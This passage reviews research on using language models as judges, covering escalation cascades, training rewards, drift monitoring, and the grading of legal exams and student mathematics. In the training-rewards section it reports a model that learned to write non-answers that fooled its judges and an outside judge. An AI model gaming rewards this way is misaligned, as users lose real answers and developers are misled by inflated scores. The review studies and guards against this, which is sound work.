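Escalating doubtful verdicts saves money only if the first judge is nearly as accurate as the costlier one on a large share of answers and its confidence identifies those answers. Confidence that matches the judge's average accuracy is not enough if that accuracy is low. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (Nandakishore, 2026) tested CLM, an open decision model that was right on only 47.5% of JudgeBench pairs and 54.9% of RewardBench pairs. A simple adjustment brought its average confidence close to its actual accuracy, but a cascade starting with CLM still had to escalate between 92% and 100% of items to keep 97% of the costlier judge's accuracy. On RewardBench, the cascade scored 85.4%, compared with 84.8% for escalating the same number of items at random.

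An accurate judge can also be a poor first stage if its confidence is uninformative. GPT-4.1 mini scored 89.1% on RewardBench, but with GPT-6 as the fallback, the cascade could accept its verdicts on only 48% of pairs there and 8% on JudgeBench. The cascades therefore cost 62% and 98% as much as GPT-6 alone. JEV was also overconfident on general chatbot responses with no source to check against, where it agreed with human labels 53.5% of the time at an average confidence of 0.91. Escalation would have helped little, since GPT-5.4 agreed with the labels only 56% of the time.

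Low confidence shows where the first judge may be wrong, but not whether a costlier judge would do better. The model in *ThinkJev* (2026) answers quickly at first and thinks for longer when its confidence is low. It escalated 98% of chess puzzles, although thinking raised accuracy only from 40.4% to 45.8%. On one group of decisions where thinking helps, accuracy rose from 52.3% to 87.5%. A developer should therefore measure how much the costlier judge improves accuracy on the escalated answers before paying for it.

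The first judge must also be cheap enough for the cascade to save money. Rafe and Das tried JEV as the second stage after Nimble-9B, an open decision model that is slower and more expensive to run than JEV. The cascade cost 7.5 times as much as JEV alone and was no more accurate.

About 100 labelled answers from the developer's own material are usually enough to check these conditions and set a threshold, provided that the developer allows for chance. Li and colleagues ran both judges on the labelled answers and scored each answer +1 if only the cascade was right, −1 if only the costly judge was right, and 0 otherwise. They then chose the lowest threshold that satisfied

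average score − 1.645 × standard deviation ÷ √(number of labels) ≥ −0.02

This is a cautious estimate of the accuracy lost, with a tolerance of two percentage points. On the 100 PPE pairs, a threshold of 0.9 lost exactly two points on average, which was within the tolerance. But the cautious estimate was 4.3 points, so the rule gave a threshold of 0.95, which lost none.

In simulations, choosing the threshold by the average alone produced a cascade that lost more than two points 40% to 50% of the time, regardless of the number of labels. The cautious rule reduced this to about 5% with 96 labels. With separate thresholds for RewardBench and JudgeBench, it fell to 0.6%. Mixed samples are risky because results on easy pairs can hide losses on hard ones. For example, a threshold chosen for GPT-5.6 on 96 mixed pairs, only 32 of them from JudgeBench, later lost 4.8 points on JudgeBench.

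Even the cautious rule can underestimate the cascade's loss. If the cascade and the costly judge are both right or both wrong on each of the 100 labelled answers, the estimated loss is zero, yet a cascade that loses three points would produce such a sample about 5% of the time. A second labelled sample is a sensible precaution when errors have serious consequences.

The cascade in the second test saved about $4 per 1,000 verdicts, so it would need roughly 120,000 verdicts to recover the $500 cost of 100 labels. For smaller jobs, a developer without labels can run both judges on a sample and count how often the costly judge disagrees with a verdict from the cheaper judge that the cascade would accept. If these disagreements occur on 1% of all sampled answers, the cascade can be at most one point less accurate than the costly judge on that sample. Running GPT-6 on 1,000 answers costs about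 $12.

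## Training rewards, live monitoring and expert grading

A labelled sample shows how well a judge grades the answers in that sample, but both the answers and the judge can change in real use. Training keeps shifting a model's answers toward those that score higher, and a provider can update the judge that monitors a live product. Expert grading is more stable and needs far fewer verdicts, but each verdict may decide whether a person passes an exam.

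### Training a model on a judge's scores

A judge that supplies training rewards must give many verdicts, and its errors can have serious consequences. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models for up to 1,200 steps with a batch size of 1,024. A full run needed either about 1.2 million or about 9.8 million verdicts, depending on whether the batch size counts single answers or prompts with eight answers each. If the judge's errors spoil a run, the developer pays for it, and users are also affected if nobody notices the problem before release.

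OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was the reference judge, whose scores counted as correct. Smaller Qwen3 judges learned to imitate those scores, from 0 to 9, and then supplied the rewards for training Llama 3.1 8B and two other models. During training, the reference judge scored each model's answers to 1,000 held-out requests. If the rewards rise while the reference scores fall, the model has learned to get higher scores from its Qwen3 judge without giving better answers.

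That happened with every judge that gave a score without reasoning. Most of the trained models earned the maximum reward of 9, but their reference scores had fallen sharply by the end. Larger judges only delayed the fall. Rubrics that the reference judge wrote for each request didn't prevent it either, though they raised a 14-billion-parameter judge's agreement with the reference judge from 87.8 to 89.7, where 100 is perfect.

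When judges reasoned first, the reference scores kept rising, most steeply after 700 to 1,000 steps. The judges' agreement on a fixed test would not have predicted this, because a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned agreed with the reference less (85.9) than the 14-billion-parameter judge that didn't (87.8).

The rise was misleading. Liu and colleagues read about 100 of the Llama model's answers and found that it had stopped doing what users asked and instead wrote text that led judges to rate a non-answer highly. The reference judge still rated these non-answers highly after they rewrote its prompt to warn against the pattern. GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training, also rated them highly. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, the small Llama model scored 89.6% with GPT-4.1 as judge, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss both come from OpenAI,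 so another developer's judge might have caught the problem.

Judges that averaged 982 tokens of reasoning also led to higher reference scores than those that averaged 200 or 43. But exploitation produced the highest scores, so this result isn't evidence that longer reasoning by the judge trains better models. Longer reasoning also takes more compute. The reasoning judges ran on 32 GPUs, as many as the training itself, for up to about 120 hours.

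### An experiment with the opposite ranking

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained models to write stories and found that judges without reasoning usually worked better than judges with it. The model wrote two stories for each prompt, and a Qwen3 judge compared them in both orders. A run of 460 steps with 192 prompts per step required about 177,000 verdicts. The reference judge was a larger Qwen3 model trained on Reddit votes, which agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs.

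Judges that reasoned were more accurate on fixed test pairs at every size. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, training with the judge that answered immediately produced the better writer, according to the reference. Across all eight, the writers trained with immediate judges led by an average of 126 Elo points at the best point of each run, which on the usual scale means winning about two-thirds of comparisons. Within one judge's own training, a version that was 79.2% accurate produced a better writer than a later version that was 82.3% accurate.

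The evidence that these stories were really better is weak. A second judge, also a Qwen model, preferred the stories from the runs without reasoning in 42 of 80 comparisons, which is close to chance. At the highest-rated point in one of those runs, 94% of the stories had the same opening line.

The two studies may conflict less than their rankings suggest. In both, the judge whose training most resembled the reference judge's seemed to give better rewards. In the story experiment, the reference judge answers without reasoning, as the winning judges did. In the other study, the reference judge reasons, and the winning judges had learned from its written reasoning. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without that written reasoning, the models exploited them much as they had exploited the judges that didn't reason. The rankings may therefore depend less on chain-of-thought than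 on how closely a judge copies the reference judge, including its weaknesses. Raychev and colleagues raised a similar possibility but did not test it.

In a third experiment, *SHE* (2025) trained a model to rate the relevance of search results in online shopping and tested it on 13,000 labelled samples from live use. Rewards from a model that writes text raised macro-F1 by 0.62 points over the baseline, compared with 0.27 for one that outputs only a score. The 0.35-point difference is small, and the two reward models may differ in more than whether they write out reasons.

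One precaution is to use a separate judge that plays no part in training. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses one to examine answers that the training reward scored above the original model's and label those that avoid the task. Answers that exploit the training reward can fool a separate judge too, as GPT-4.1's verdicts show, so people still need to read a sample of answers, especially after a sudden rise in scores.

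A developer can also use critiques to train the judge before the rewards begin. *EnGRICH* (2026) does this with human critiques, then freezes the judge and trains the model without them. The developer pays for the critiques once rather than for every verdict, of which there may be millions.

### Telling a worse product from a changed judge

In live monitoring, engineers watch average scores, so a single wrong verdict rarely matters, but an error in the average may lead them to undo a harmless update or to miss a decline that leaves customers with a worse product.

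In *Who Drifted*, Li describes a monitoring program in which a cheap judge scores every answer and a strong judge scores a random sample. The program uses the strong judge's scores to correct the cheap judge's average, so the sample has to represent all the answers, not just the doubtful ones that a cascade would send to the strong judge. The program raises an alarm when quality on any topic falls below its usual level.

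Because the strong judge may also change, it keeps re-scoring the fixed set of human-labelled answers, called anchors, and a second alarm sounds when its scores on them shift. If the anchor alarm sounds before the product alarm, or within a set number of answers after it, the program attributes the change to the judge, and otherwise to the product.

Suppose the strong judge samples 30% of a million answers and re-scores one anchor for every five answers:

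| Calls | Number | Price per call | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap judge, every answer | 1,000,000 | $0.000195 | $195 |
| Strong judge, 30% sample | 300,000 | $0.00156 | $468 |
| Strong judge, anchors | 200,000 | $0.00156 | $312 |
| Total | 1,500,000 | | $975 |

The strong judge alone would cost $1,560 for the million answers, so this set-up costs 62.5% as much. Human labels for 200 anchors, at the illustrative $5 each, would add a one-time cost of $1,000.

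Monitoring also needs a statistical test that stays reliable under constant checking. A common method compares recent scores with the old average after every new score, at a 5% significance level. Each comparison adds another chance of error, and the method raised a false alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed. Li instead uses a series of bets. Each bet starts with one unit and grows if the judge's scores on the anchors keep moving in one direction. If the judge hasn't changed, the chance that a bet ever reaches 100 units is at most 1%. Five grading criteria with two directions each make ten bets, so the total chance of a false alarm is at most 10%. In the tests it was about 3%.

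The tests ran each condition 60 times on streams of 1,200 answers, with any change introduced after the 300th. One real change replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with the more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash as the strong judge. The monitor detected this in all 60 runs on chatbot answers, typically after about 500 more answers, and in 50 of 60 runs on summaries. It never attributed the change to the product, but this was an easy case because higher scores can't trigger an alarm for falling quality.

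In a harder test, the same judge was given a stricter prompt, which lowered scores and made the product look worse. With a waiting period of 300 answers, the monitor correctly flagged the judge in 110 of 120 runs on chatbot answers and in all 120 on summaries. Half of these runs also included a real decline in the product. When both change, the monitor flags only the judge, so someone still has to check the product.

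Using fewer anchors less often saves money, but it can lead the monitor to mistake a change in the judge for a change in the product. One test artificially lowered the judge's scores on chatbot answers and used a waiting period of 50 answers. The monitor wrongly attributed the drop to the product in none of 120 runs with 200 frequently used anchors, but in 98 of 120 runs with 50 anchors used a quarter as often.

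The monitor is less reliable at detecting a real decline in product quality. When quality fell on one topic where the cheap judge kept giving high scores, the monitor correctly reported the problem in 41 of 60 runs on chatbot answers and 56 of 60 on summaries. A version that cost 21% as much as using the strong judge throughout missed most of these declines.

Li did not compare judges with and without reasoning, examples or critics. At the strong judge's price, adding 500 tokens of reasoning to each of the 500,000 calls would cost $3,000 and roughly quadruple the bill. The benefit is probably small, since a constant bias matters little when the aim is to detect change. Adding reasoning or new examples would probably also shift the scores, as the stricter prompt did, so the developer would have to measure the judge against the anchors again. People also have to relabel the anchors when their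 idea of a good answer changes.

### Grading a legal exam

Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, tested three models on the entrance exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. Each model took the written part, which requires a reasoned ruling on a case. The official committee graded the three rulings, and so did GPT-4o, which gave only 24 scores in total across eight criteria. In a real exam, a wrong score could lead to a good candidate being rejected or an unqualified one being appointed, which would harm the people whose cases that person decides.

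GPT-4o had a rubric, a reference solution and an instruction to list the faults behind each score. It still gave all three models high marks:

| Ruling written by | Total from committee (of 100) | Total from GPT-4o | Use of legal provisions, committee (of 30) | Use of legal provisions, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik 2.6 (a small Polish model) | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

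The pass mark is 50. The committee found citations of articles that don't exist, real provisions applied to the wrong issue, and reasoning that contradicted itself. GPT-4o missed most of these errors. Their scores were much closer on language, where the committee gave 7, 7 and 3 points out of 10 and GPT-4o gave 8 each time. The rulings read like professional documents, and even the committee found them convincing at first.

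A preference for its own model family can't explain GPT-4o's scores, because they were almost equally generous to all three models and ranked Claude above GPT-4.1. The rubric also left out the exam's rule that a fundamental error means failure whatever the total. Adding that rule would be easy, but it would help only if the judge detected the errors.

Three rulings from one exam are too few to estimate how often a judge fails. The committee also knew that models had written the rulings, which may have made it stricter, although its members said the faults were too serious for this to matter. GPT-4o was already an old model at the time, so a current judge might do better.

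Models did much better at routine checks, such as whether an appeal was on time and how much the appellant had paid. GPT-4.1 extracted such facts from 101 cases with about 98% accuracy. Karp and colleagues conclude that models can prepare this material for a person to review, but that people must apply the law and decide the case.

### Grading students' mathematics

Current judges have similar trouble with school mathematics, where a grading error harms the student. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collected 224 students' exam answers to 14 problems. Four judges graded each answer using a reference solution that showed the points for each step, and they reasoned before giving a score.

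The best judge, Qwen 3.5 Plus, gave the expert's exact score on 37.9% of answers and was off by at least two points on 26.3%. For DeepSeek V3.2, the worst, the figures were 25.9% and 48.7%. Gemini 3 Pro did almost as well as Qwen, and several additions to its prompt made little difference:

| Grader | Exact score | Off by two points or more |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, reasoning before the score | 37.7% | 28.7% |
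| With an explicit checking step first | 35.3% | 34.8% |
| With voting | 38.8% | 31.2% |
| With two graded answers to the same problem | 38.3% | 26.0% |
| Second human grader (50 answers) | 82.0% | 0% |

With only 224 answers, the differences between the Gemini versions could be partly chance, but none came close to the human grader.

Mao and colleagues examined 64 answers on which Gemini was off by at least two points. In 26, the disagreement was about how heavily to penalise an error, and Gemini often gave too much credit for the work that followed. Another 20 involved gaps in the logic, and 18 involved missing steps or unclear presentation. In one answer, a student replaced 2 sin *x* cos *x* with 2 sin 2*x* instead of sin 2*x*. Gemini labelled this a major error, but then credited later work on the wrong function and gave 11 points out of 14, while the expert gave two. More reasoning can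 help a judge find such an error, but Gemini had already found it and deducted fewer points than the expert did.

The prompt's instruction to reward correct reasoning even when it was poorly presented may have encouraged this leniency. Both the checking version and another rewritten prompt kept that instruction, and neither experiment tested a clear rule for when the judge must stop giving credit. The two graded examples, one with a high score and one with a low score, didn't show how to award partial credit.

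Developers should also test such a judge on real students' work. Gemini's grades were off by two points or more on 12.8% of model-written answers to the same problems, less than half the rate for students' answers. Untidy writing isn't the main cause of the difference, because rewriting 72 badly graded student answers in a standard textbook style fixed the grades of only 11% of them.

Human grading is worth paying for here even at fairly modest stakes. The best judge makes a serious error on 26.3% of answers, so if an expert charges $5 per answer and avoids those errors, each avoided error costs about $19. A judge can draft comments or point out a suspicious step, but a person should set the mark when a two-point mistake could do more than $19 of harm.

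### The four additions in each use

In this table, "tested" means that a study tried the addition in that use, "inferred" means that the conclusion comes from prices or from related experiments, and "unknown" means that the evidence here doesn't settle it:

| Addition | Training rewards | Live monitoring | Expert grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | Tested: Liu and colleagues got higher scores through exploitation, and Raychev and colleagues usually got better results without reasoning | Inferred: about four times the cost, probably for little benefit | Tested: an extra checking step didn't improve maths grades |
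| Few-shot examples | Unknown | Inferred: cheap with caching, but a change of examples can shift scores | Tested: little effect on maths grades, though three examples helped with interviews |
| Cross-examination or critique | Unknown for each reward; *EnGRICH* uses critiques only to train the judge | Inferred: one critique per strong call would add about $2,000 per million answers | Unknown |
| Third-party judge | Tested as an outside check: GPT-4.1 also fell for the exploitation | Inferred: a second provider's judge is unlikely to change at the same time, but human-labelled anchors are still necessary | Tested: judges unrelated to the author still made large errors, and in medicine models ranked their own answers too high |
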